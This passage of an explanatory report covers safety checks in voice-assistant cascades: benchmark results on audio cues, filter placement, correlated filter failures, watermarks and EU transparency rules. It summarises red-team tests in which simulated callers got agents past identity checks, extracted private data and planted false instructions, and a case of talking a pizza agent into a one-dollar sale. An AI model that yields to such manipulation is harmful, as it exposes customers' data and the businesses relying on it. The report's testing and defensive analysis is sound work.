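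VoxSafeBench tests whether AI models respond properly to such sounds. It covers speech language models, which take in audio directly, but not cascades. Wang and colleagues ran eight versions of models from Google, OpenAI and several Chinese developers on 22 tasks in English and Chinese. The 26,372 test items concern safety, fairness and privacy, and fall into two tiers.

Tier 1 covers risks that lie in the words themselves, such as when a user asks for help with something harmful or wants the model to repeat a secret password. Each item exists as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied voices and background sounds. Models that refused openly harmful requests in text mostly refused them in speech too. But they did not always protect secrets, such as account numbers, as well in speech as in text. Gemini-3-Pro leaked them in 24 percent of text items and 78 percent of clean speech items.

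In Tier 2, the words are harmless and only the sound signals a risk. For example, a child asks how to use a power drill, or someone raises a private medical matter while other people talk nearby. To make sure the words alone didn't reveal the risk, the researchers had a language model read each transcript without the audio and flag any request that a careful assistant would refuse or hedge on. A person then checked that an adult in a quiet room could ask the question and deserve a straight answer. The researchers rewrote or dropped items that failed either check.

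They also wrote the missing fact into the transcript, such as "The speaker is a child", and gave it to three text models. For each cue, the text models' safest result was a suitable response to between 89 and 100 percent of the safety items. The speech models did much worse from sound alone, even though every Tier 2 prompt included a reminder that voices and background sounds might matter. GPT-4o-Audio gave the child a direct answer every time.

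Failure to detect the sound was often not the reason for an unsafe response. The table shows results for Gemini-3-Pro, which had the best overall score. A response counted as safe if the model acknowledged the cue and either added a warning or declined.

| Cue in the audio | Identified the cue when asked | Responded safely to the audio | Responded safely with the cue in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
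| Child speaking | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Child in the background | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| Angry speaker asking about a dangerous tool | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |

Wang and colleagues use the term "speech grounding gap" for the difference between recognising a cue and acting on it. Anger was an exception, because Gemini-3-Pro often failed to calm the speaker even when the anger was stated in writing. Some weaker models couldn't identify the cues at all.

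Most of the speech was synthetic, so the researchers had three adults record some of the same scripts. Average scores changed by no more than 3.2 points. The researchers could not check children's voices or slurred speech this way. They deliberately made the cues prominent, so real calls may be harder.

The benign-transcript design determines the result for a cascade that passes on only text, before anyone runs the test. A child and an adult who ask about the drill produce the same transcript, so the language model has no basis for treating them differently. A better language model would not help, and stricter refusals would protect the child only by turning away adults as well. The assistant could ask the caller's age, but it would then depend on an honest answer.

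Losing the sound also has advantages. When two speakers gave identical qualifications in different voices, the speech models usually favoured one of them. Even with a neutral option, they avoided an unjustified preference in only 14.3 percent of cases. A cascade would give its language model two identical texts, unless recognition errors made them differ. Most speech models also guessed personal facts from a voice. Gemini-3-Flash placed speakers in the right income group 51.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent expected by chance. A language model that receives only a transcript can't infer these facts from the voice.

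### What a recogniser vendor could pass on

Along with the transcript, A's vendor could send a confidence score for each word, which is the recogniser's estimate of how likely the word is to be right. The score is useful if it is well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten words with a score of 0.9 are correct. The vendor could also send alternative readings, which in the pharmacy case might have included both "I can take" and "I can't take". D's software could then ask the caller to clarify whenever the most likely readings disagreed about a negation, a dose or a drug name.

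Labels could describe the sound itself. Speaker labels mark who is talking and would show that a second person had joined the call. Sound-event labels mark sounds such as crying, coughing or an alarm. A text model given a written label might do better than a speech model. Suppose a detector found children as often as Gemini-3-Pro did, and the language model acted on the label as often as Gemini-3-Pro acted on the written cue. If the two rates are independent, the cascade would respond safely to about 71 percent of children (0.831 × 0.85), against 39.5 percent for Gemini-3-Pro working from audio alone. The detector would also mistake some adults for children, and the pharmacy would have to decide how many such mistakes to accept.

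Some vendors already provide confidence scores, as Google and Deepgram did with the transcripts that Ellis and colleagues used. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many integrators act on these scores. Jiang and colleagues built a cascade that gave its language model only the transcript and instructions. Some signals are lost even earlier. Whisper has a setting that discards text when the recogniser estimates that nobody spoke, but Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a common program for running AI models, does not offer it.

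None of these signals catches every error, because a recogniser can assign high confidence to a wrong transcript. Inventions are especially hard to spot in a transcript because they read like normal speech. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) concludes that text features alone cannot detect them reliably. Barański and colleagues did better with a detector that uses Whisper's internal calculations, but it caught only 58.5 percent of the clips with inventions, and 46 percent of its warnings were false. If A runs on its vendor's computers, only the vendor can use such a detector. But D decides what the assistant does after a warning, so a useful warning system needs both companies.

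Passing on more about the voice can also bring legal restrictions in Europe. The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include the voice. It bans such systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, it generally classes them as high-risk and requires deployers to inform people exposed to them. The Act's recitals, which explain its rules, exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue from this definition. They also exclude detecting a raised voice or a whisper, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

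The wording of a label can therefore matter. "Crying" may only describe a sound, while "distressed" is an inference about emotion. "Slurred speech" probably describes a physical state, but it may count as health data if it is attached to an identifiable caller, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection. "Child" may fall under the AI Act's separate rules on sorting people by biometric data. Inferring distress from the words alone uses no biometric data, so it falls outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition. So A's vendor has a legal reason to send plain text, even when a label could help a caller in danger.

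## Where refusals and content filters should sit

If A's vendor sends only plain text, integrator D has to decide which checks to build around it and where to put them. Harmful content can be stopped by a refusal, in which the language model itself does not do what was asked, or by a filter, a separate program that can block or replace an input or an output.

### Six checkpoints in one turn

The table follows one turn from the caller's voice to the assistant's reply.

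| Checkpoint | What a check there receives | What it misses | Added delay | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw audio | Words, voice and background sounds | The customer's records, the reply | More than a second for a thorough check, unless it runs alongside later stages | D, or A's vendor if it offers one |
| Transcript | The recognised words | Recognition errors, and everything in the sound | Under a tenth of a second | D |
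| The model's refusal | Transcript, conversation so far, instructions, tool results | Recognition errors, and everything in the sound | Almost none | B's vendor through training, D and the pharmacy through instructions |
| Tool call | The requested action and its details | Harm done by words alone | A little for each call | D, and whoever runs the database |
| Reply text | The words the assistant is about to speak | Recognition errors, and the synthesiser's mistakes | From a few hundredths of a second to several seconds, depending on the design | D, or B's vendor if its service includes a filter |
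| Finished audio | The speech the caller will hear | Actions already taken, and whether the advice suits the caller | A second round of recognition, if the check compares words | D, or C's vendor |

A filter on raw audio can respond to a scream or a child's voice, which a transcript leaves out. *AudioGuard* (2026) describes a filter with one branch that classifies the sound and another that transcribes the speech with Whisper and classifies the text. Rules then combine the results, so the same words can be treated differently when a child says them. Its accuracy averaged 87.1 percent across seven test sets, against 74.0 percent for Gemini 3, the best of the general models compared. But AudioGuard's developers built three of those sets, and on the other four its lead was only about 4 percentage points.

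AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per recording and Gemini 3 took 3.2. Both times are longer than LiveKit's figure for how long a whole cascade takes to start answering. D could run such a filter alongside the later stages and stop the reply if the filter flagged a problem, but the caller might already have heard part of the reply.

Access to the audio doesn't guarantee a better judgement. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) had AI judges assess 24,000 spoken dialogues, each with one unsafe turn, from the audio, the transcript or both. The audio contained evidence missing from the transcripts, but adding it to a transcript didn't help every judge and sometimes made the judgement worse. In VoxSafeBench, too, models often recognised a child's voice but answered as if to an adult.

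Transcript filters are faster. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) puts the delay at 180 to 220 milliseconds for transcribing speech and 50 to 100 milliseconds for classifying the text. A cascade has to transcribe the speech anyway, so only the classifying adds to the wait. WebRTC.ventures, a company that builds voice agents, screens each finished turn this way and removes sensitive details, including health information, before the language model receives the text. A pharmacy would have to set up such a filter carefully, because it could delete the remark about ibuprofen along with the caller's address.

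Filters also wrongly flag ordinary business talk. In *Configure input guardrails for an OpenShift AI voice agent* (2026), Mike Hepburn of the software company Red Hat describes adding ready-made filters to a demonstration agent that takes pizza orders. Hepburn had found that a caller could talk the agent into selling a pizza for one dollar. The manipulation filter flagged the agent's own security instructions, and a gibberish filter flagged the menu because a list of food names looks like random text. The same filter might flag a list of drug names. Hepburn then limited input screening to the caller's latest message and dropped the gibberish filter for most replies. Screening one message at a time avoids false alarms, but it can miss a harmful request that builds up over several turns.

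Only a check on the finished audio can catch the synthesiser's mistakes, such as a wrongly spoken dose. D could transcribe the audio and compare it with the written reply, but that would introduce a second set of recognition errors. A check that the audio is marked as AI-generated would also belong here.

### Refusals depend on instructions from several firms

A refusal by the language model adds almost no delay, and the model usually receives more of the conversation than a filter does. But several firms influence when it refuses. The model's developer trains it to decline certain requests and can also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. D adds instructions for the product, the pharmacy may add more, and the caller's words come last.

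*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes the intended order of authority as model developer first, then deployer, then user. Each firm can typically see only the instructions it wrote, and the user can see none of the firms' instructions. D might tell the model to ask about allergies before recommending a medicine, while the pharmacy tells it to keep calls short. Both instructions are sensible, and it's possible that neither firm has read the other's.

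To test whether the position of information changes a model's answers, researchers gave six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same fact about a user, such as being a Christian, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The models then described 50 demographic groups. For each group, the researchers measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions that different users received. When the fact was in the system prompt, the average gap was wider for five models and practically unchanged for GPT-4o-mini. The position also affected how the models ranked candidates for scarce resources such as organ transplants.

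The study measured bias and couldn't measure refusals, because its prompts included an instruction not to refuse. But it shows that putting the same information in a different layer can change a model's behaviour, and that an outside firm may be unable to find out why.

*VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) measured refusals using a benchmark of 6,134 synthetic spoken requests in English and six Indian languages. Of these, 736 ask the assistant to use its tools for something harmful, such as fraud or harassment. The paper tested six systems. Three were cascades that combined the same speech recogniser, Whisper, with different language models, and three were speech language models that received the audio directly. All six were instructed to refuse harmful requests, and another language model judged whether they did.

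| System | Refused in English | Refused in Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper with Gemma 3 27B | 59.6% | 38.2% |
| Whisper with Qwen3 8B | 56.0% | 46.5% |
| Whisper with Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 47.1% |
| KimiAudio 7B | 51.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 19.7% | 4.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 7B | 7.5% | 15.3% |

The best system refused only about three in five harmful requests in English. Replacing Gemma with Llama lowered the English refusal rate by about 21 percentage points, with the same recogniser, instructions and requests. In the Indian languages, however, the Llama cascade refused most often of the three and the Gemma cascade least often, so an integrator that compared them only in English would have chosen the worst one for callers who speak those languages.

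Refusals also depended heavily on the refusal instruction. When Jain and colleagues removed it for a sample of English and Hindi requests, refusals fell to about a quarter of their former level in the Gemma and Llama cascades, but fell only moderately in the Qwen3 cascade and KimiAudio. So D can change how often the assistant refuses by editing one paragraph of instructions, and the pharmacy can too if D lets it edit them.

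The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers left out closed commercial assistants to save money, so these percentages don't describe today's leading products. The comparison between the cascades should stay useful for longer, because only the language model differed between them. An integrator that switches to a cheaper model, or replaces one because a vendor has withdrawn its service, needs to retest refusals in every language its callers use.

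### Limiting what the assistant can do

An assistant can cause harm through its actions as well as its words. *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) tested seven audio language models from OpenAI, Google and the Qwen family as agents for a bank, an IT help desk and a logistics company. Their tools and databases worked much like those in a cascade, although the models themselves were not cascades.

Another AI model played callers with harmful aims, using five personalities and up to ten turns per call. Each agent faced 250 of these conversations. The researchers ran the test both with agents that could read customer records directly and with agents that could only send queries to an intermediate program and use the results. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the seven models.

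| What the caller tried to do | Agent reads records directly | Agent sends queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Get past the identity check | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
| Obtain private data | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
| Gain powers the caller should not have | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
| Plant false instructions or records | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |
| Waste the service's resources | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% |

Restricting database access stopped the first two kinds of misuse without any change to the models, because an agent can't read out a record it doesn't have. The restriction did much less against callers who wanted the agent to do something it was able to do. Planting false instructions succeeded slightly more often against all five OpenAI and Google models, though with so few conversations a difference of a few points may be chance.

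The agents' instructions may have contributed to these failures. The bank agent's system prompt included the instruction "NEVER refuse to help or redirect customers to other channels". A real bank might write a similar instruction so that callers don't have to wait for staff, which could weaken the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

A pharmacy's language model should be able to request a repeat prescription but not approve one. D's software, or the pharmacy's own database, can check who the caller is and what that person may order. This check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it still works after D changes models.

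Every check on a tool call takes time. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, notes that a long task can involve dozens or even hundreds of calls, so the delays add up. Its filter runs once, just before the final reply, and examines the whole record of what the agent did. This can stop a harmful reply but not undo a payment the agent has already made. For one of its tests, the laboratory kept only 35 cases, because in many others the harm had happened before the reply. A pharmacy call rarely needs more than a few tool calls, so the delay would probably be acceptable if D ran a check before each one that changes a record or spends money.

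### Checking a reply while the assistant speaks

A language model writes its reply as a stream of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Most cascades start speaking before the reply is complete, which makes filtering harder. At 80 tokens a second, a model takes two seconds to write a 160-token reply. A filter that needs the whole reply adds most of that time to the caller's wait, however fast the filter is. Hepburn's filters at Red Hat needed the whole reply, although the pizza agent had relied on streaming.

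D could start the speech at once and interrupt it if the filter objects. At 150 words a minute, a filter that halts playback two seconds late has let five words out:

(150 ÷ 60) × 2 = 5

A website can remove text from the screen, sometimes before anyone has read it, but a voice assistant can't take back even a five-word instruction like "Take two ibuprofen tablets now" once the caller has heard it.

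Engineers have three main ways to check a reply before it is finished. The simplest is to pause after each sentence until a filter approves it. Another is to check each sentence while the model writes the next, and release only approved sentences. The third is to check every token as it appears.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared pausing after each segment of a reply to check it with checking it while the model writes the next one. Each check took about 36 milliseconds. An average reply had 16 segments of about ten tokens each, so pausing added 576 milliseconds in total. Checking while the model wrote added 36 milliseconds, because only the last check delayed the reply. The delay stayed at that level for models writing 20 to 160 tokens a second, but at 320 tokens a second the filter began to fall behind and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. These delays were calculated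 by replaying stored replies, not measured on a live service.

Across five test sets, the filter caught 90.5 percent of unsafe replies within two sentences. A caller would have heard at least the first two sentences of the other unsafe replies, though those sentences may have been harmless. The filter also stopped 7.41 percent of safe replies. If that rate applied to a pharmacy and turns were independent, about 54 percent of ten-turn calls would include at least one wrongly blocked reply (1 − 0.9259¹⁰). The pharmacy's rate would probably be lower, because some test sets contain safe replies chosen to resemble unsafe ones, but D would have to measure it.

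Filters that judge token by token can intervene earlier, but a few words often reveal little about where a sentence is going. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) trained such a filter on 29,000 pairs of requests and replies with a label on every token. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, avoid those labels, which are expensive to produce. They train their filter, StreamGuard, to forecast where a reply is heading. For an unfinished reply, other language models write 16 possible continuations, and a safety model scores each completed version for harm. The average becomes the target that the filter learns to predict:

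risk of the unfinished reply = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₆) / 16

The opening "To build a bomb, first you must" gives no dangerous instructions, but most continuations would, so it receives a high score.

StreamGuard intervened in time on 92.6 percent of 813 unsafe replies and missed 4.9 percent. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a token-by-token filter from 2025, intervened in time on 89.9 percent and missed 7.9 percent. Each StreamGuard decision took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds. But Kavumba and colleagues counted an intervention as timely if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence. That standard is too loose for a voice assistant that sends words to the synthesiser immediately, because the caller could hear most of the unsafe sentence.

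How well a filter appears to work also depends on the test. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-Stream caught only about 70 percent of unsafe replies within two sentences. Each research group found that its own filter was better, and neither tested spoken replies.

Speech makes it easier to check each sentence before the caller hears it, because language models write much faster than people speak. A ten-word sentence takes four seconds to say, which leaves ample time for a 36-millisecond check of the next sentence. D could therefore hold back every sentence until a filter approves it, and the caller would notice at most a slightly longer wait for the first. For a pharmacy, this seems better than interrupting speech that has already started.

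### When two filters fail together

An integrator may hope that a second filter will catch what the first one misses. That depends on whether they miss the same turns. Suppose two filters use the same transcript. Each catches 90 percent of harmful turns when the transcript is right and none when it is wrong, and the transcript is wrong in 5 percent of harmful turns. One filter alone misses:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.10) = 0.145, or 14.5 percent

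If the filters' misses were independent, both would miss 0.145², or 2.1 percent. In fact, both always miss when the transcript is wrong. Even if their misses are independent whenever the transcript is right, the share that both miss is:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10) = 0.0595, or 5.95 percent

That is almost three times the independent figure. Adding more filters on the same transcript could never bring the share below 5 percent. The 5 percent may be an underestimate for harmful turns, since Ivry and Watanabe found recognition errors more common in some categories of unsafe speech.

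The example is a case of a general result. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) credits Eckhardt and Lee with showing that separately developed versions of a program will fail together if some cases are harder than others. For two filters with the same chance of missing any given turn, the relationship is:

P(both miss) = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate between turns

In the example, this is 2.10 + 3.85 = 5.95 percent. The variance comes from the difference between correctly and incorrectly transcribed turns. A similar pattern appears in defences against attempts to talk a model out of its rules. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that 71 percent of the association between failures of such defences came from how easily each case made the unprotected model misbehave.

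A weaker filter can therefore be more useful than a strong one if it uses a different input from the first filter. Suppose D replaces the second transcript filter with one that checks the audio and catches 60 percent of harmful turns. If its misses are independent of the first filter's, both miss 0.145 × 0.40, or 5.8 percent, which is slightly better than two transcript filters that each catch 90 percent. Real misses would not be fully independent, because a noisy phone line makes both the recogniser and the audio filter less accurate.

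### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), a paper about computer networks by Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark, proposes a principle for placing checks. If a function needs knowledge that exists only at the ends of a system, it belongs there, because the parts in between can't provide it completely. A partial version in the middle may still be worth including to improve performance.

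The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file between two computers. Checks on each network link can catch errors in transmission, but a fault inside a machine can still corrupt the file between checks. Only comparing the final copy with the original covers every step. The paper describes a network at MIT in which every link had its own check, so programmers assumed that their files were safe. One faulty machine swapped pairs of bytes while copying data internally and damaged the source code of an operating system. The owners had to compare their files with old printouts by hand.

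The pharmacy's cascade has the same weakness, because nobody compared the final understanding with what the caller had said.

Saltzer, Reed and Clark also argue that in a live call, the network should deliver sound quickly even if some of it is lost, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat it. A recorded message needs a more reliable network, since the listener can't ask. A call to a voice assistant is live, but lost speech can be recovered this way only if somebody designs the assistant to ask the caller to repeat it.

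On this argument, the caller and the pharmacy have the knowledge that matters. The caller knows which medicines they can't take, and the pharmacy knows its products and may have the caller's records. Strictly speaking, integrator D is in the middle, but only its software can ask the caller a question and hold back the advice until they answer. The argument therefore implies that D should have the main job of building the check and the pharmacy should decide which facts need one. It doesn't settle who should pay when the check fails.

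The argument is much weaker for misuse, because it assumes both ends are cooperating. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the caller was the attacker, so asking the caller to confirm a fraudulent request would have achieved nothing.

The best reason for upstream checks is that the integrator may also be careless. B's vendor supplies many integrators, and some of them will never add a filter or test a refusal. A refusal trained into the model protects all of their callers. The vendor is also well placed to recognise requests that would be harmful in almost any product, such as help with fraud. But it can't tell that ordinary advice about ibuprofen is dangerous for a particular caller if the fact that makes it dangerous was lost from the transcript.

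Jain and colleagues' results show that this upstream protection can be weak. In two of the three cascades, most refusals disappeared when an instruction that the integrator would normally write was removed, so an integrator who carelessly left it out would have lost most of the protection. The Qwen3 cascade kept more of its refusals, which suggests that vendors can train models to depend less on the integrator's instructions.

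D has the main duty to prevent misunderstandings because the vendors lack the knowledge to do it. For requests that are harmful whoever makes them, B's vendor should provide protection that works even when D does nothing, and D should also limit what the tools can do.

### Would reading the fact back have caught the pharmacy error?

None of the content filters would have stopped the ibuprofen advice. The transcript, "I can take ibuprofen", is harmless, and the reply suits someone who can take it. A second filter working from the same transcript would also have passed the reply. To prevent this injury through refusals, B's vendor, upstream, would have had to make the model refuse to recommend any painkiller. Checking the pharmacy's records could have helped, but only if the records mentioned the problem and the assistant had identified the caller.

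Reading the remark back would probably have caught the error, but only if the caller noticed the mistake and objected, and the recogniser transcribed the objection correctly. Suppose 90 percent of callers object and the recogniser gets 95 percent of the objections right. Reading back would then catch 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, of these errors. These rates are invented, but D could measure the real ones in test calls.

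The rule that triggers the question also matters. If D's software read back only stated allergies and intolerances, it would not have asked in this case, because the transcript no longer stated one. Reading back every remark that names a medicine would have worked, because the transcript still contained the word "ibuprofen". That rule would fail if the recogniser missed the name of the medicine instead.

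To avoid relying on the earlier transcript, D could have the assistant ask every caller which medicines they can't take and read the answer back before it recommends anything. That adds at least one turn to every call about medicines, including the many in which the recogniser made no mistake.

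## Synthetic speech: permission, disclosure and marking

The checks described so far concern what an assistant says. The synthesiser also gives it a voice, which may be copied from a real person and may lead callers to think a person is speaking. C's vendor can check whether the voice's owner agreed to its use, but only integrator D and the pharmacy can make sure callers know they are talking to a machine.

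### What a synthesis vendor can check

C's vendor knows the text, the chosen voice and the customer's account, but not who is listening, why the call is taking place or what anyone has told the listener. This limits what it can learn by screening text. A text filter can catch open threats and familiar scam scripts, but whether speech is harmful often depends on who says it to whom. For example, a bank and a fraudster posing as a bank might both say, "Please read me the code we just sent you."

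Consent is easier to check, because the vendor has a recording of the voice a customer wants to clone. The vendor can ask the speaker to record a statement of agreement, then compare the voice in the statement with the voice in the sample. Microsoft required such a statement for custom voices, according to its 2025 documentation. That year, ElevenLabs made customers read a prompt aloud before it built its most accurate clones, but for quick clones it accepted the customer's assurance that they had permission. It also blocked attempts to clone the voices of certain politicians.

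A matching statement shows that the speaker agreed once. Suppose the pharmacy has C clone its chief pharmacist's voice, and she later resigns and withdraws her permission. C will keep producing her voice until someone tells it to stop, because it has no other way to find out that she has withdrawn permission.

Vendors leave disclosure to their customers for the same reason. In 2025, OpenAI required developers to tell users clearly that the voice was AI-generated, and Microsoft had a similar rule. Neither company would normally know whether an integrator had complied. Vendors often revise these policies, so D has to check the current version.

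### How an audio watermark works

C's vendor can also mark the sound itself with an audio watermark, a pattern that software can detect but people should not notice. Modern systems use two neural networks, an embedder that adds the pattern and a detector that looks for it. According to *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026), developers train the two together so that the mark is hard to hear and easy to recover.

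In a common design, the embedder takes a piece of speech and calculates a faint signal to add to it:

marked speech = original speech + faint signal

During training, the developers damage the marked speech before the detector receives it, for example by compressing it or adding noise. The embedder learns to place the pattern where it will survive that damage, and the detector learns to find what is left. Some marks carry a message, such as a code for the vendor. A "zero-bit" mark carries no message, so the detector can only detect whether the mark is present. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) presents a mark of this kind.

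The detector produces a score, and its operator chooses the threshold above which a recording counts as marked. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more of the marked recordings but also wrongly flags more unmarked ones. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate.

### Which marks survive

*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) tested three watermarks on audio that had passed through several codecs (programs that compress and rebuild sound). The table shows how often the detector still found each watermark.

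| Codec | DeltaMark | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 32 kbps | 100% | 100% | 96.7% |
| AAC, 64 kbps | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DAC, setting q9 | 99.5% | 91.0% | 0% |
| DAC, setting q8 | 98.7% | 76.7% | 0% |
| DAC, setting q7 | 96.5% | 55.2% | 0% |
| TiCodec | 6.9% | 0% | 0% |

MP3 and AAC are conventional codecs, which mostly discard the detail listeners would miss least. DAC and TiCodec are neural codecs, which reduce speech to a short series of codes and generate new sound from them, so the result can sound the same without containing the mark. DeltaMark survived best, but its detector wrongly flagged 0.2 to 1.0 percent of unmarked audio, while the detectors for the other two flagged none.

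*NeuMark* (2026) reports the same pattern. AudioSeal and similar marks held up well under ordinary sound processing but deteriorated severely under neural codecs, and every method tested had difficulty with changes of speed. Juvela found, however, that marks trained against two neural codecs, Mimi and SNAC, showed promising resistance to codecs not used in training, with little loss of sound quality. A mark's strength therefore depends partly on which kinds of damage its developers anticipated.

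These results don't show what happens to a mark on a phone call. A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz, so it removes any part of the mark outside that range. Mobile networks use their own speech codecs and may fill in missing data. If someone plays a call through a loudspeaker and records it again, the room adds echo and noise, and small timing differences between the devices could cause the same problem as a change of speed. D could test this by placing calls over ordinary lines, recording them at the far end and running the detector on the recordings.

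### What a promise of marked audio covers

When C's vendor promises that its audio is marked, its promise applies to the audio as it leaves its servers. D may then convert the format, mix in background music or cut a reply short, and the phone network compresses whatever D sends, so the vendor can keep its promise even if no mark reaches the caller.

A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a recording is genuine. Suppose an investigator has equal numbers of human recordings and AudioSeal-marked synthetic ones, and all of them have passed through DAC at setting q7. The detector misses 44.8 percent of the synthetic recordings and raises no false alarms. Among the recordings in which it finds no mark, the synthetic share is:

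0.448 ÷ (0.448 + 1) = 0.31, or 31 percent

A more useful promise would specify the detection rate for speech of a stated length after a named phone codec, the false alarm rate, and who can use the detector. Even then, the mark would be little help during a call, because the listener would have to record the voice and submit the recording. The mark is more useful afterwards, for instance if someone edits a clip of the assistant and presents it as a real pharmacist's words.

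### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires both a notice to the caller and a mark in the audio. It defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 50(1) requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people are informed they are dealing with AI. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. D built the pharmacy's assistant and sells it under its own name, so D has both duties.

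The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission approved the English text on 20 July 2026, and its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that the guidelines would apply once it had formally adopted all the language versions. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, now describes the guidelines as adopted and provides the translations.

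Applied to the pharmacy's assistant, the guidelines suggest the following division.

| Party | Must it ensure that callers are told? | Must it mark output? |
|---|---|---|
| A, recogniser | No, a transcription tool does not converse with callers | No, a plain transcript is exempt |
| B, language model | No, if it supplies only a model | No, if it supplies only a model, though the Commission encourages it |
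| C, synthesiser | No, it has no exchange with the caller | Probably, if it sells a finished speech service; only encouraged if it supplies just a model |
| D, integrator | Yes | Yes |
| Pharmacy, deployer | Only if the voice counts as a deepfake | No, unless it becomes a provider itself |

The text that B sends to C needs no mark as long as it passes only between machines, because the marking duty applies to content that people receive. If D also emailed callers an AI-written summary, the summary would need a mark too.

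C's position depends on what it sells. The guidelines treat a company as a provider if it offers a generative application that other firms can build into their processes without modifying it. A hosted speech service seems to fit that description, while downloadable weights may not. The pharmacy could become the provider if it had the assistant built and launched it under its own brand.

Under the Act, a deepfake is AI-generated or altered audio, image or video that resembles existing people or things and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission interprets "existing" to include realistic people who could plausibly exist. The clearest risk is a clone of the chief pharmacist's voice, which the pharmacy, as deployer, would have to disclose. A clear announcement that the voice is AI-generated could serve both this purpose and D's.

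### What callers must hear

A watermark doesn't satisfy the duty to inform callers, because they can't hear it. For phone calls, the guidelines recommend a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A tone alone or a vague reference to an "assistant" is not enough. D can't skip the notice by arguing that the voice is obviously artificial, because the Commission rules out that exception for services open to a public that includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities.

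One notice before the conversation will usually be enough, but the Commission considers reminders likely to be necessary in riskier settings. Its examples include health advice and elderly users, and both apply to a pharmacy. The assistant must also say it is AI whenever a caller asks what it is or seems confused.

A fixed recording played before the cascade starts meets the first requirement but not the later ones. D's own software could add reminders at set intervals and answer questions such as "Are you a real person?" with a fixed reply, though the recogniser would still have to transcribe the question correctly.

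Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty, but the duty to inform callers was not delayed. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities will do most of the enforcing, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

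### Relying on the synthesiser's mark

D doesn't have to add the watermark itself. Paragraph 74 of the guidelines lets a provider rely on marking by an upstream model provider or a specialist firm, as long as that marking meets the requirements of Article 50(2). The provider of the finished system remains responsible for demonstrating compliance and must ensure that people who may hear the output can detect the mark.

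Oliver Belitz, a partner at the law firm Bird & Bird, writes in Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice*: "Reliance is permitted; responsibility is not transferable." Belitz advises integrators to examine the supplier's documentation, run their own tests and keep proof of both. Belitz describes marking by suppliers as close to an industry convention for images but only partly available for audio, so the mark may be missing. Belitz therefore recommends asking whether it applies to output delivered through the programming interface that integrators use.

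D therefore needs to test again whenever C's vendor changes its voices or D changes its phone supplier. A certificate from C's vendor would help show that the mark was there at the start, but not what D's software then did to it.

If C supplies no suitable watermark, D can add one to the finished audio before sending it to the caller. When D saves a recording as a file, it can also attach signed metadata, a tamper-evident record stating that the content is AI-generated. An ordinary phone call has no file to carry this metadata, so the watermark matters more there.

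### Does a recorded phone call escape the marking duty?

Paragraph 88 describes a possible exemption for speech generated in real time. It applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- people consume the content immediately, and nobody records, stores or distributes it
- marking is not technically feasible
- the people exposed to the content know that it is AI-generated

A recorded call fails the first condition, so the pharmacy can't use the exemption for calls that it or D records. The paragraph makes no exception for recordings kept only briefly or only for training staff.

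An unrecorded call doesn't qualify automatically either. Under the guidelines, feasibility depends on the technology available for the particular system, not on what the provider can afford. If C's vendor already offers a live voice with a mark in it, D would struggle to show that marking is impossible. D might have a better argument if tests showed that no available mark survived its phone line. The guidelines don't settle what happens if the caller records the conversation on their own phone. Their examples are video games and virtual reality, where the provider usually has more control over what leaves the system.

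D could try to keep the exemption by recording only the caller's side and saving the assistant's replies as text. D would then store no synthetic speech, although a regulator might still object to keeping the generated text. But after an injury, nobody could check whether C had spoken a dose correctly, because the text would show only what C was supposed to say. For a pharmacy, it seems better to record both sides and mark the speech than to discard evidence to avoid marking.

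### What the code of practice asks of model suppliers

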